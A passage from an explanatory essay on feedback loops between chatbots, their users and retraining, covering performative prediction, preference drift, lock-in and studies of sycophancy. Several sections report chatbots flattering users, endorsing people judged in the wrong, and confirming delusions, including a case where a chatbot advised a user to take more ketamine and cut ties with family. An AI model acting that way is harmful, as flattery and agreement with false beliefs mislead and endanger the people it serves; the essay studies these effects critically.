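| 3 | 5.65 | 17.27 | 6.18 |
| Settles at | 5 | Never | 5 |

With β = 0.6, the predictions settle at 2/(1 − 0.6) = 5, where the next prediction equals the current one. The effect of the mistaken starting value fades, since the distance from 5 shrinks to 60% of its size each round and is below a tenth of the original after five rounds. The feedback still has a lasting effect, because without it the prediction would be 2. In general, retraining settles at αf*/(1 − β), so a feedback strength of 0.6 multiplies the stable signal by 2.5, and one of 0.9 multiplies it by ten.

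The delays on a map show how long these rounds take. Five rounds take under three weeks on the garden-tool retailer's help-page path, but two and a half years if the only route back is a retraining every six months.

A negative β describes self-defeating predictions, as when a navigation system sends everyone down an empty road and congests it. The values then swing from one side of the stable point to the other, and the swings fade if β is above −1.

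With β = 1.1, users return more than the model put in, and each change is 10% larger than the last. A real loop of this kind would eventually hit some limit, such as the number of minutes in a day. The developer can stop the growth earlier by adding a penalty to the loss, δ times the square of the prediction, which pulls every prediction towards zero. The recursion becomes

next prediction = (αf* + β × current prediction) / (1 + δ)

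and it settles whenever β lies between −(1 + δ) and 1 + δ. With δ = 0.5 the predictions settle at 2/(1 + 0.5 − 1.1) = 5. That this matches the earlier 5 is a coincidence of the numbers. A penalty of 1 would give 2.2 and a penalty of 0.2 would give 20, so the level now depends on a setting the developer picked.

### Estimating feedback strength

Two retrainings are enough to recover β if nothing else changes. In the example with β = 0.6, the prediction falls by 1.2 minutes and then by 0.72. Subtracting one step of the recursion from the next removes the stable signal, which leaves

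β = 0.72 / 1.2 = 0.6

The signal is then 6.8 − 0.6 × 8 = 2, and the stable point is 2/(1 − 0.6) = 5. The developer could therefore stop after two rounds and move straight to the stable point. If training included a penalty, the ratio must be multiplied by 1 + δ. In the last column of the table, the two changes are 0.8 and 0.587. Their ratio is 0.733, and multiplying it by 1.5 recovers 1.1.

This calculation assumes unlimited data. If chance differences in the training data move each retrained prediction by up to 0.1 minutes, the estimate of β could fall anywhere from 0.45 to 0.78, and the implied multiplier on the stable signal anywhere from 1.8 to 4.6. A larger first change makes the estimate more precise, because the same errors are smaller relative to it.

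Changes in the outside world distort the estimate more. If a popular television series raises the appeal of detective stories from 2 to 2.5 minutes between the two retrainings, the second prediction is 6.58 instead of 6.08. The changes in the prediction are now 1.2 and 0.22, and the estimate drops to 0.18. If the appeal falls to 1.5 instead, the estimate is 1.02, and the loop would wrongly appear to grow without limit. More rounds don't fix this if the world keeps changing, because the ratio mixes the loop's effect with the effect of outside changes.

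Comparing two models at the same time avoids much of this. Suppose the app predicts 8 minutes for half of its users and 6 for the other half, and promotes the stories accordingly. During the television series, the two halves spend 7.3 and 6.1 minutes. The series affects both halves alike, so dividing the 1.2-minute difference between them by the 2-minute difference in predictions gives 0.6 again. The comparison fails if users in one half influence those in the other, for example by recommending stories to each other.

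*Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) models data that respond partly to the deployed model and partly to outside events, and concludes that with this drift, developers can no longer aim to settle on one fixed model. The effect of the starting model may still fade with retraining. In Hardt's recursion, two models with different histories grow more alike as long as β stays safely between −1 and 1, even if the target they follow keeps moving.

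### What survives retraining

Suppose ghost stories would hold users for 3 minutes on their own merits and detective stories for 2. With β = 0.6 for both, the predictions settle at 7.5 and 5 minutes. Retraining has inflated both by a factor of 2.5, so ghost stories still rank first, by the same 50%. But a rule that depends on the level, such as "commission more of anything above 4 minutes", would approve both kinds of story, although neither reaches 4 minutes on its own merits.

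Hardt shows that the ranking can survive even very strong feedback if the developer rescales the predictions after each round, so that only their proportions carry over. If clicks depend 90% on how a platform ranks its items and 10% on the items' quality, repeated retraining still eventually settles on quality. But with those weights, his measure of the distance from the right proportions is only guaranteed to shrink by a tenth per round, so reducing it tenfold could take 22 rounds, or 11 years for a company that retrains twice a year.

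This guarantee holds only if feedback strength is the same for everything the model ranks. If β is 0.6 for detective stories but only 0.2 for ghost stories, the predictions settle at 5 and 3.75, and the order reverses. This could matter for chatbots, because praise may well have stronger feedback than correction. Pleased users come back and click, while corrected users may leave. If so, a retrained model could rank praise above correction even among users who value correction more.

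### When users change too

In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) study a loop in which users choose among a model's outputs, the developer trains the next model on those choices, and users' tastes shift towards the outputs they see. The loop is easier to follow if we first hold tastes fixed.

An invented chatbot writes half of its answers in a plain style and half in a chatty one. It shows answers in pairs, and the company trains the next version only on the answers that users pick. Given one answer of each style, users pick the chatty one 60% of the time. Some pairs contain two answers in the same style, and then the choice makes no difference to the mix. If p is the chatty share, the next share is

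p² + 2p(1 − p) × 0.6

and it goes from 50% to 55%, 60% and 65%, reaching 89% after ten rounds. Nobody's taste has changed, and four in ten comparisons would still go to the plain style, but that style is disappearing.

Now suppose the company fills half of each training set with reference data, in this case human answers split evenly between the chatty and plain styles. The chatty share then settles near 55% from any starting point. Users still get somewhat more of the style they prefer, and the plain style remains available.

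The paper's selection rule covers any number of candidates. A user picks each with a probability proportional to e^(τ × reward), where the reward measures how well the candidate's features match the user's tastes and τ is how sharply users choose. With a very large number of candidates this becomes the same exponential formula that Shapira and his co-authors used for preference training. Tastes then move after each round:

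new taste = (1 − d) × old taste + d × average features of the new model's outputs

where d is the drift rate. (The paper writes it β, but it is not feedback strength.)

When users' tastes are fixed and there is no reference data, the kind of output they like best eventually takes over, as long as it is present at the start. If tastes drift, each kind of output has a possible end state in which the model produces only that kind and users have come to like it best. An early lead can then matter more than what users originally wanted.

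For example, suppose the chatty style starts at 20%, users again pick it in 60% of mixed pairs, and τ = 1. If users' tastes were fixed, the chatty style would take over completely. If their tastes instead move a fifth of the way towards the model's outputs in each round, its share rises to 26% in three rounds and then declines towards zero. By the third round, users have seen so much of the plain style that they pick the chatty one in only 49% of mixed pairs.

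With enough reference data, the system reaches the same end state wherever it starts, but the proof requires a great deal of this data. For the proof to hold at τ = 1, less than 0.3% of the training data can come from users' selections. At τ = 5, the value in the paper's main experiments, the limit is about one example in ten billion. Wei and colleagues note that these limits assume the worst case and that larger shares of user-selected data can work in practice, so the evidence for realistic mixtures comes from their experiments.

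The main experiment used an image model and a public collection of pictures in ten classes, including airplanes and cats. In each of 20 rounds, the model generated 10,000 images, a program simulating users selected 5,000 of them, and the model trained on the result. When the simulated users started out preferring airplanes, the share of airplanes rose from about 10% to over 95%. Cats became dominant when the simulated users preferred them instead. With 90% reference data, all classes stayed near their original shares under either preference. With 50% reference data, airplanes settled at around 50%.

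The mix of reference data also made a difference. Wei and colleagues wanted each of four classes to keep at least 8% of the output, and assigned these classes higher collection costs. Evenly mixed reference data missed this target when it made up half of each training set. A mixture weighted towards the four classes met it with only a third, at a slightly higher total cost. Evenly mixed data also met the target at 80% of the training set, but cost about 50% more than the weighted mixture.

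The text experiment used GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, and news stories on four topics. When the simulated users preferred sports, sports stories exceeded 90% of the output after ten rounds. Reference data again limited the effect, but not exactly as the theory predicts. The mix of topics fluctuated from round to round, and GPT-2 didn't produce equal shares of each topic even when all its training data was evenly mixed. The equations leave out the errors that a real language model adds to the loop.

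The experiments support the claim about selection much better than the claim about changing tastes. All the users were simulated, and in the main runs their tastes moved by only 1% per round. The runs ended differently because the users started with different preferences, which would also happen if tastes were fixed. Raising the drift rate to 30% slowed the takeover at first, because the model's early outputs were still varied and pulled tastes towards variety. Only measurements on people can settle whether their tastes follow a chatbot's output, and how quickly.

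### Whether taste has a stable signal

Hardt's result depends on some part of the outcome being independent of the model. This is easy to accept for factual questions. The retailer's guarantee covers batteries for one year, and chats don't change that. But a stable signal helps only if the people giving feedback can see it, and the woman with the bakery plan couldn't tell what her plan lacked.

Ratings may be an unreliable signal on matters of taste and opinion. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that ratings range from genuine preferences to answers people give only because someone asked. They think ratings of clear differences in quality are probably sound, but they are more doubtful about ratings of political neutrality, harm or emotional support. As a precedent, they cite a 1964 study of public opinion in which researchers asked people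 the same political questions months apart, and the answers on some issues were close to random.

They also re-examined two existing sets of ratings. Leaving out the least consistent raters reversed the majority verdict on whether content was harmful for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. Removing any group of raters will overturn some narrow majorities, so not all of those reversals come from inconsistency. But the inconsistent ratings leaned in one direction, so collecting more of them would not cancel the error.

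Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested how firmly people hold such preferences. Fifty participants compared pairs of chatbot answers and explained their choices. In 200 cases, the explanation page secretly showed the answer they had rejected, and participants did not object in 91% of those cases. One participant chose an answer that linked the name "morning star" to Venus. When the page showed the other answer, which wrongly described Lucifer as a planet, the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

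This doesn't prove that the original choices were empty, since people may simply have trusted the page, and 40% of participants showed some awareness of the swaps. It is harder to explain away the fact that participants agreed with the data set's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, when chance would give 50%. Wu also cites earlier experiments in which people who accepted a swapped choice between faces carried it into later choices, and in which reversing people's political answers shifted their voting intentions. Those experiments come closer to the kind of dependence that would undermine Hardt's assumption, because what people saw changed what they later preferred. But they relied on deliberate deception by an experimenter, which differs from months of ordinary chatbot use.

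If the signal is weak, with α small but above zero, rescaled retraining still moves towards it slowly. If α is zero, each round returns the ranking it started with, so the ranking reflects only the first model. A developer could test for a signal by giving two separate groups of users models with different rankings and retraining each model on its own group's feedback. If the rankings move closer together over several rounds, the users are contributing something that doesn't come from the model. If they stay apart, either there is no signal or the feedback is too strong for the signal to show in the time available.

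Even a signal that passes this test may not be one the developer wants. Cheng and colleagues, for example, found a preference for sycophantic answers. If that preference existed before chatbots and doesn't depend on them, it is a stable signal in Hardt's sense, and retraining on ratings will preserve it.

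## Measuring how users change

The simulations of drifting taste had to assume how fast users move towards what a model shows them. Experiments and field studies can measure this in people. They cover changes in the words people use, their opinions, how they judge their own conduct, how much they rely on a model and how they write to it. Most measure only how the model affects the user, so they do not show a closed loop.

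### Wording

Vocabulary offers the firmest evidence, because researchers can compare today's speech with recordings from before chatbots existed. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues found that "delve" and similar words became more common in podcasts (*Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, 2024), and a later revision extends the data to April 2026. They kept the 824,634 episodes that a classifier judged unscripted, since a script may contain text pasted from a chatbot.

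Words can become popular for reasons unrelated to ChatGPT, so the researchers compared each word with a weighted combination of words that ChatGPT neither favours nor avoids. They chose the weights so that the combination's use matched the word's own trend before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Between 13 and 18 months after release, "delve" appeared in 44% more science and technology podcast episodes than this comparison predicted (95% confidence interval 22% to 63%). The increase was a little over 30% in education and business podcasts, with none in sports. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common, though only 13 of those increases were statistically significant.

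Use of "delve" then peaked in mid-2024 and later fell below the predicted level, by 15% in science podcasts and 30% in business ones. By then the word was widely known as a sign of AI writing, and OpenAI's newer models used it far less. Speakers may have avoided the word or encountered it less often. The fall below the predicted level suggests avoidance, but the newer models also use "delve" less than people do, so their text could also have reduced its use in speech. Other words typical of AI writing, such as "boast" and "meticulous", have stayed common.

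If OpenAI dropped the word because people mocked it, this was a complete damping loop, in which the model changed people's speech, people noticed, and OpenAI changed the model. Yakura and colleagues describe OpenAI as reacting this way, but the order of events doesn't establish why the models changed.

Their experiment isolates a chatbot's effect on how people speak. The 496 participants played 12 rounds of a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". They then spent three minutes on unrelated puzzles and described new pictures aloud, with no chatbot present. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23%. Each participant's synonym was chosen at random, so the chatbot caused the difference. Only 15 participants noticed anything odd about its vocabulary. However, people copy human partners to a similar degree,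 and the experiment followed participants for only minutes, so it provides little evidence about months of use.

Reference data anchors training only if it is independent of the model. The podcast results show that speech recorded since 2022 is no longer fully independent, although the influence measured so far involves only a few dozen words.

### Opinions

Evidence on opinions comes mainly from short laboratory tasks. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 experiment by Jakesch and colleagues in which people wrote with an opinionated language model, which shifted the opinions in the finished texts. A writer's text can change without their own opinion changing, and either change can contribute to a feedback loop. Someone who accepts a slanted sentence to save time and then posts it adds that slant to the public text a later model may learn from, whatever they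 privately think.

Experiments by Glickman and Sharot come closer to a closed loop, because bias grew as people and AI systems interacted. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* cites them as support but argues that such laboratory tasks, like sorting images into two classes, don't represent ordinary use. In a sorting task the participant has little at stake and no one else to ask, so the effect sizes measured there may not carry over to political discussions with a chatbot.

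### Judgement

Larger experiments have studied how people judge their own behaviour. Cheng and colleagues published a version of their work in *Science* in March 2026 that adds a third experiment on conflicts between people, for a total of 2,405 participants. Some participants imagined themselves in a dilemma in which Reddit users had judged the person to be in the wrong, then read one reply. Others discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot over eight turns. Each experiment randomly assigned participants to replies that either endorsed or criticised the person's actions. The table shows the difference endorsement made, in points on a scale from 1 to 7.

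| Experiment | Participants | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dilemma, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dilemma, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The effect was smallest when the conflict was real, perhaps because people hold firmer views about their own past. It still appeared in what participants wrote to the other person. Of those who had received criticism, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received endorsement.

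Neither a warmer tone nor a label saying that an AI wrote the reply changed these judgements. Participants trusted a reply less when they thought an AI had written it, but the reply influenced them just as much. Telling users that they are talking to a machine is therefore unlikely to protect them from its flattery.

The experiments had no neutral reply because participants tended to read neutral answers as approval, so some of the difference may come from criticism making people more contrite. Cheng and colleagues also tested 11 models on 2,000 Reddit posts whose writers the community had judged to be in the wrong. The models endorsed the writer in 51% of cases on average, so a person with such a conflict has a good chance of getting an endorsing answer. These results show only how chatbots affect users, not how users affect chatbots, since the chatbot learned nothing from the participants.

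### Ratings of real conversations

Sharma and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic or with its researchers, looked for similar effects in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They used Claude to flag conversations that could lead a user to hold false beliefs, adopt someone else's moral judgements, or act in ways that don't reflect their own values. They call this disempowerment potential. An example of the third type is a user who asks Claude to write messages to a romantic partner and sends them unchanged.

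Severe cases of each type appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. The most common was a severe risk of false beliefs, at 0.076%, or about 1,100 conversations in the sample. Moderate or severe cases made up about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, but less than 1% of those on software. In a validation test, over 95% of Claude's severity ratings fell within one level of a human's. The scale has only four levels, so Claude and the human could still have disagreed about whether many conversations were "moderate" or "severe".

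The ratings come from a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations in which users had clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential of any type received a larger share of thumbs-up than average, even when the user showed signs of having adopted a false belief. The exception was conversations in which the user had acted on Claude's words against their own values, often because these users came back to express regret. People seem to mark a conversation down once they recognise the harm, which is hard to do when the harm is a false belief.

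Nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more critical answer, so the ratings don't prove that they preferred the harmful one. People who bring emotional problems to a chatbot may give high ratings in general. The result does show the link from user to rating in the bakery loop with real ratings. Whether the loop closes depends on how the provider uses those ratings in training.

The share of flagged conversations in the rated set also rose between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp increase around June. A reinforcing loop could produce such a rise, but so could users becoming more willing to confide in Claude, or a change in which users rate conversations. Sharma and colleagues found that an increase in conversations on high-risk topics explained only part of the rise. New versions of Claude came out in May, but the rise took several months, so their release alone doesn't explain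 it.

### Reliance

Cheng and colleagues found that people were about 13% more willing to return to a model after sycophantic answers, but this measures what people intended after one session. A study of reliance would have to follow people until they found it hard to manage without the model.

Sharma and colleagues found conversations that fit this description. Some users asked whether to shower or eat first, or said that their brain could not hold structure alone. Among 3,850 conversations with moderate or severe reliance, roughly a quarter came from people whose other support had collapsed. But these are single conversations, so they don't show whether isolation led people to use a chatbot heavily or heavy use isolated them.

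Only an experiment that assigns some people to prolonged use can distinguish between these explanations. Sharma and colleagues cite two randomised trials of sustained interaction with AI, and neither found a discernible long-term benefit to users' mental health or well-being. That counts against the idea that heavy users return because the chatbot is helping them, though it doesn't show that the use harmed them. So even the one-way effect of chatbot use on reliance is uncertain, and no study here measures the full feedback loop.

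### Prompting

Users also change how they write to a model once they know its habits. For *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) collected 3,600 posts and 140,416 comments written in the second half of 2025 on a Reddit forum about ChatGPT. Users described countering flattery by giving the chatbot a critical persona or by phrasing their requests as commands.

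If such a prompt works, it closes a damping loop within seconds, without retraining. The study records what users said they did but doesn't measure whether the answers improved. It also can't show how many people use such prompts, because the researchers found the posts by searching for words related to sycophancy.

People may change their behaviour to influence a future model. Communications of the ACM's *Role Reversals* describes a Washington University experiment with the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, neither gets any money. Participants who believed their choices would train an AI rejected unfair offers more often, to teach it fairness. They kept rejecting them later, when no AI was involved.

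This complicates learning preferences from feedback, because people may give different feedback when they know it trains a model. A thumbs-down may express what a user wants from this answer or what they think a chatbot should learn. The experiment shows that people's choices changed, but not whether a model trained on those choices would treat later users differently.

### How belief can escalate in one conversation

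Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness, started using a chatbot for office work in early 2025. Within weeks he believed he was trapped in a false universe. On the chatbot's advice, he took more ketamine and cut ties with his family. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) uses a formal model to test whether a chatbot's agreement alone could produce such certainty, even in someone who reasons perfectly.

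The woman with the bakery plan can stand in for their user. Suppose the plan will in fact fail, and she starts out undecided. Each round of the conversation has four steps:

1. She says whether she thinks the plan will work, and voices each view as often as she believes it. At 60% confidence, she says yes in 60% of rounds.
2. The chatbot looks up two facts. Each points to the truth with probability 3/5 and away from it with probability 2/5.
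3. An impartial chatbot reports one of the two at random. A sycophantic one reports, or invents, whatever best supports what she has just said.
4. She updates her belief by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, and assumes that the chatbot is impartial.

A claim in favour of the plan is 1.5 times as likely if the plan is good as if it is bad (3/5 divided by 2/5), so each favourable claim multiplies her odds that the plan is good by 1.5. If there are no unfavourable claims, one favourable claim raises her confidence from 50% to 60%, three raise it to 77%, and twelve raise it above 99%.

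The chatbot has no aim of convincing her of anything. But as her confidence grows, she voices it more often and gets more support for it. Take a chatbot that is sycophantic in half of its replies and impartial in the rest. If her confidence is q, the share of claims in favour of the plan is

0.5 × q + 0.5 × 0.4

which exceeds one half once q is above 60%. From then on, she tends to move further from the truth. A few favourable claims early in the conversation can be enough to start this.

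Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy and counted the simulated users who at some point became 99% certain of a false claim. Almost none did with an impartial chatbot. Half did with one that was always sycophantic, because its replies did not depend on the truth. Sycophancy in just one reply out of ten raised the rate significantly, and the paper cites an estimate that leading models are sycophantic 50% to 70% of the time. At every level, a chatbot that invented claims at random misled fewer users than a sycophantic one, so agreeing with users did harm beyond that of giving them false information.

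Forbidding the chatbot to invent facts reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. With two true facts to choose from, the chatbot can find one that favours the doomed plan in 64% of rounds (1 − 0.6²), compared with 40% if it chose at random. For the half-sycophantic chatbot, the restriction raises the tipping point from 60% confidence to about 92%. Far fewer users reach that level, but true statements still make those who do more confident.

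Warning users also helped only partly. In another version, the user knows exactly how the chatbot might flatter her and estimates how sycophantic it is as the conversation goes on, but some users still become certain of the falsehood. Torres and Allan Brooks, who believed he had made a fundamental mathematical discovery, both came to suspect flattery but continued.

The model leaves out what users hear from other people, which is an important protection. If the woman also asks a baker, she gets evidence that doesn't depend on what she told the chatbot. The model's settings are also arbitrary, so the simulated rates aren't forecasts for real users. In the model, a conversation can make a user falsely certain even when their only mistake is trusting the chatbot, and sometimes even when they don't make that mistake.

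The pattern also appears in real chat logs. Sharma and colleagues examined 7,200 Claude conversations with a moderate or severe risk of false beliefs, and most of them escalated. Users brought a suspicion, such as that colleagues were watching them, Claude confirmed it, and they built a larger theory on that. Claude usually agreed with users and rarely made things up, which fits the simulated chatbot that uses only true facts. Conversations in which users handed over moral judgements or personal decisions mostly stayed level. These findings are approximate, because a model derived them from summaries of groups of conversations.

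A chat log can show a chatbot agreeing with a user's delusion and the delusion then escalating, but a person whose delusion was growing anyway could leave a similar log. To show that the agreement drove the escalation, researchers would have to compare these conversations with ones in which the chatbot disagreed.

Collected cases can't show how common such spirals are. According to Chandra and colleagues, the Human Line Project has documented almost 300, and others have linked serious cases to at least 14 deaths. These figures don't show how many people used chatbots, and they leave out everyone who never came forward. Some of the people counted might also have developed similar beliefs without a chatbot. The Claude study measured a rate, finding signs that a user had adopted a false belief in 0.048% of conversations, about 720 in the sample. That rate is per conversation, not per person,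 and it excludes beliefs that users never mentioned. Because it is so low, a small number of wrongly flagged conversations could make up much of the total.

### The lock-in hypothesis

A similar process could involve many users at once. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu et al.) defines lock-in as a state in which one set of beliefs becomes and stays dominant while the alternatives fade. The paper attributes lock-in to people counting the same evidence twice.

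Suppose 100 people who plan to open bakeries are each estimating how many months of savings a new bakery needs. In every round, each person learns something new but imprecise, updates their estimate and tells the same chatbot. The chatbot combines all the estimates and sends everyone the result. Each person treats this as independent advice, although their own estimate is already in it. They become more confident than they should be and report that confidence to the chatbot, which passes it on to the rest.

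In the formulas, N is the number of users plus the one model. The weight that the model gives to each user's estimate is λ1, and the weight that each user gives to the model's is λ2, where 1 means as much trust as in one's own. (Neither has anything to do with the λ in preference training.) A piece of evidence reaches the model with weight λ1 and returns to each of the N − 1 users with weight λ1λ2. One full circuit therefore multiplies its total weight by

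(N − 1)λ1λ2

and the threshold is (N − 1)λ1λ2 = 1. Qiu and his co-authors prove that at or below it, everyone eventually arrives at the truth. Above it, the probability of that is zero. With N = 101, the threshold is 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1, so lock-in follows if users and model each give the other's estimates more than a tenth of full weight.

The product acts like the feedback strength in the earlier recursion. When it is above 1, old evidence gains weight each time around the loop while new evidence arrives at a steady rate, so chance results from the first few rounds outweigh everything people learn later. In simulations, the group's estimate approached the truth when the product was 0.9, but at 1.1 the group became confident in a wrong value in every run.

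Under the theorem, a group is wrong if it misses the truth by any amount, so a group that settles on 13.9 months when the truth is 14 counts as locked in. Since each person's errors are independent, they partly cancel in a large group, and the result may be close to the truth. The model is more worrying when people share a bias from the start, but the theorem doesn't cover that case.

Whether the threshold is crossed also depends on how trust changes with group size. If the weights stayed fixed as N grew into the millions, even tiny ones would be enough to cross it. Qiu and his co-authors doubt that they stay fixed, since a poll of five million people may sway a reader less than a talk with five friends. If the model averages its users, λ1 is 1/(N − 1) and the product equals λ2. Lock-in would then require people to trust the model more than they trust themselves. Some may, but that is a much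 stronger condition than the example with 0.1 suggests. Fact-checking and learning from sources other than people also counteract lock-in.

To see the process in ordinary language, the same researchers gave 100 simulated people starting opinions from a Reddit debating forum. GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model, played all 100 people and an "authority" that read their statements and sent back a summary. The four topics included whether a shrinking population is good for future generations. Another model rated each opinion from 0 to 1. On every topic, the group converged near one end, at about 0.1 or 0.9. On one topic, a group that started divided was tightly clustered after 200 rounds.

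The set-up favours this outcome, because the instructions told the simulated people how far to trust the authority, those people never received new evidence, and one model played every role. But plain averaging would have ended near the middle, so something in how the model summarises or adopts opinions pushed the group towards an extreme. The simulation doesn't show whether real people would move the same way.

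### The WildChat test

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* takes its evidence from real users from WildChat, a public record of 837,989 conversations by 167,062 people on a site that gave access to ChatGPT. If lock-in is under way, users' messages should become less varied over time. Variety should also start to fall faster whenever the model is replaced by a new version trained on newer human data.

The researchers had a model extract more than five million concepts from the conversations and arranged them in a tree, with specific concepts at the tips of the branches. Their main measure, lineage diversity, is based on the size of the smallest branch that contains both concepts in a randomly drawn pair. It is 1 if the concepts are unrelated and 0 if they are identical. In a tree of 10,000 concepts, a value of 0.5 means that pairs typically share a branch of 100. The main analysis covers only concepts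 related to morality, politics or religion, about 2.5% of the total.

The researchers tested for the effect of new versions with a regression kink design, which looks for a bend in a trend at a known date. Suppose diversity falls by 0.01 a month before a switch to a new version and by 0.03 a month after it. The slope has changed, though the level need not jump on the day. The researchers fit one curve to the data on each side of the date and compare the two slopes at that date. Most outside influences, such as a gradual change in who uses the site, should bend the trend gradually, so a sharp bend on the date of the switch suggests that the switch caused it. The method fails if something else changes abruptly at the same time.

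On the main measure, the slope of the trend decreased at all three switches in the data. Diversity in GPT-4 conversations also fell over the whole period. For GPT-3.5, the results depended on the measure.

| Measure | GPT-3.5 messages over the whole period | Bend at the last GPT-3.5 switch | Effect of new versions on the same user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lineage diversity, moral and political concepts (main) | Rose | Downwards | Lower, p = 0.07 |
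| Lineage diversity, all messages | Fell | Downwards | Lower, p = 0.50 |
| Lineage diversity, without templated messages | Rose | Unclear | Lower, p = 0.35 |
| Depth in the tree at which pairs meet | Fell | Unclear | Lower, p = 0.98 |
| Evenness of the spread across topics | Unclear | Unclear | Lower, p = 0.04 |
| Difference in topics between conversations | Rose | Unclear | Lower, p = 0.03 |

The last column comes from a test that follows individual users, to check whether the bends only reflect different people arriving. It covers the most active 1% of users, about 180 to 270 people depending on the measure, and adjusts for date, language, message length and other factors. All six estimates show lower diversity after new versions. The p-value is the probability of a result at least that strong if new versions had no effect. Only two of the six estimates are significant at the usual limit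 of 0.05, and the main measure narrowly misses it. The six estimates describe largely the same users and messages, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

The increases in diversity matter as much as the falls. On the main measure, GPT-3.5 users' messages about moral and political subjects became more varied over the period, possibly because people keep discovering new uses for a chatbot. In a further analysis, diversity fell with use among heavy users and rose among light ones. Qiu and his co-authors suspect that the rise among light users partly reflects people who found the answers narrow and left.

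These results don't establish lock-in, for two reasons. First, messages show what people ask about, and a user can ask about fewer moral questions without changing any belief. Second, a change in the trend on the day the model version changes is evidence only that the model affects its users. A new version with a different tone or better programming skills could change what people type even if it had learned nothing from earlier users. The authors call the evidence early-stage and are not certain why the drops occurred. A provider could learn more by randomly assigning users to different versions.

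### What users notice

User resistance is the most obvious force against all of these loops, and it depends on which manipulations users recognise. In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2025) showed 34 people pairs of chatbot answers, one manipulative and one neutral, in 11 scenarios. Participants readily spotted an overconfident tone, a commercial agenda or a request for private information. They often took flattery and politeness for normal chatbot behaviour, especially when they were concentrating on a task. Most resisted a manipulation once they saw it as deceptive, but a smaller group accepted or even preferred it because it was comforting or convenient.

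The Reddit users in Noshin and colleagues' study had more effective ways to detect flattery than reading one answer closely. Some gave ChatGPT deliberately bad business ideas to see whether it would object. Others presented their own work as someone else's, asked the same question with a different slant, or compared the answer with another chatbot's. Each method lets users learn how the chatbot behaves apart from the belief under discussion, which the simulated user in the formal model had no way to do.

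These tests take effort and some prior doubt, so people are least likely to try them where the influence is least visible. Almost no one in the synonym experiment noticed the chatbot's choice of words. Use of "delve" declined only after the word had become a public joke, and people whose chatbot agrees with them about a quarrel get no similar warning. Even people who recognize the influence don't always resist it. Noshin and colleagues found that people dealing with trauma, mental illness or isolation often knowingly sought out affirming answers because they found them supportive.

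## Choosing which user signals to train on

Users who knowingly seek out affirming answers also click on them, reply to them and return for more. A provider can record all of this behavior and chooses which records to use as reward signals in the next round of training. That choice largely determines the strength of a feedback loop through ratings, because a preference that never enters training can't change the model's weights.

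### What each signal records

None of the usual signals directly measures whether an answer helped. Each one records something a user did, often within seconds of reading.

| Signal | Who supplies it | What it measures | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs and emoji reactions | The few users who click | Approval on first reading | Users also approve of praise they can't check |
| Side-by-side choices | Users or paid raters | Which of two answers someone prefers | The result depends on who chooses and what they are asked |
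| Accepted code | Every programmer who sees a suggestion | Whether it looked right at the time | Short, safe suggestions do best |
| Edits and retained code | Every programmer who uses the result | Whether the work lasted | Bad code also lasts if nobody checks it |
| Follow-up messages | Users who carry on talking | Specific complaints, and thanks | People thank an assistant that failed |
| Return visits | Every user | Whether people keep using the product | People also return out of habit or dependence |

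Users rarely click feedback buttons. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) report that users of Meta's chatbot attached a heart emoji to only about 0.1% of messages. The hearts clustered in conversations about companionship, recommendations and personal writing, and users often sent one to say goodbye. Button design may also discourage clicking. In *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026) examined 32 products together with eBay and found that feedback tools were often hard to find, used unclear terms and gave users little reason to use them.

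Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because they correlated with continued use. When the share of hearts on a user's first day was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher. This is the difference between a 50% chance of staying and a chance of about 52%. But people who already like the chatbot may both send hearts and stay, so the correlation doesn't show that answers that receive hearts make users return.

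Follow-up messages carry much more information than clicks. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) took 1,000 complaints and corrections from real conversations and had two models rewrite the criticised answers, with and without the user's comment. The larger model fixed the problem 89% of the time with the comment and 70% without it, while the smaller one fixed it 53% of the time with the comment and 26% without it. These fixes were judged automatically, and human checks agreed only weakly with the verdicts. Human checks agreed well with the automatic verdicts in a parallel test with planted errors, where the comments also helped.

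Another model, acting as judge, often failed to choose the better rewrite. When only the rewrite with the comment had fixed the problem, the judge chose it in 34% of cases for the larger model and 54% for the smaller one. A provider that uses a model to select which user corrections to keep may therefore discard the ones it most needs. Keeping all of them would not work either, because only about half applied to everyone who asks the same question. For example, a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan is expressing a personal preference.

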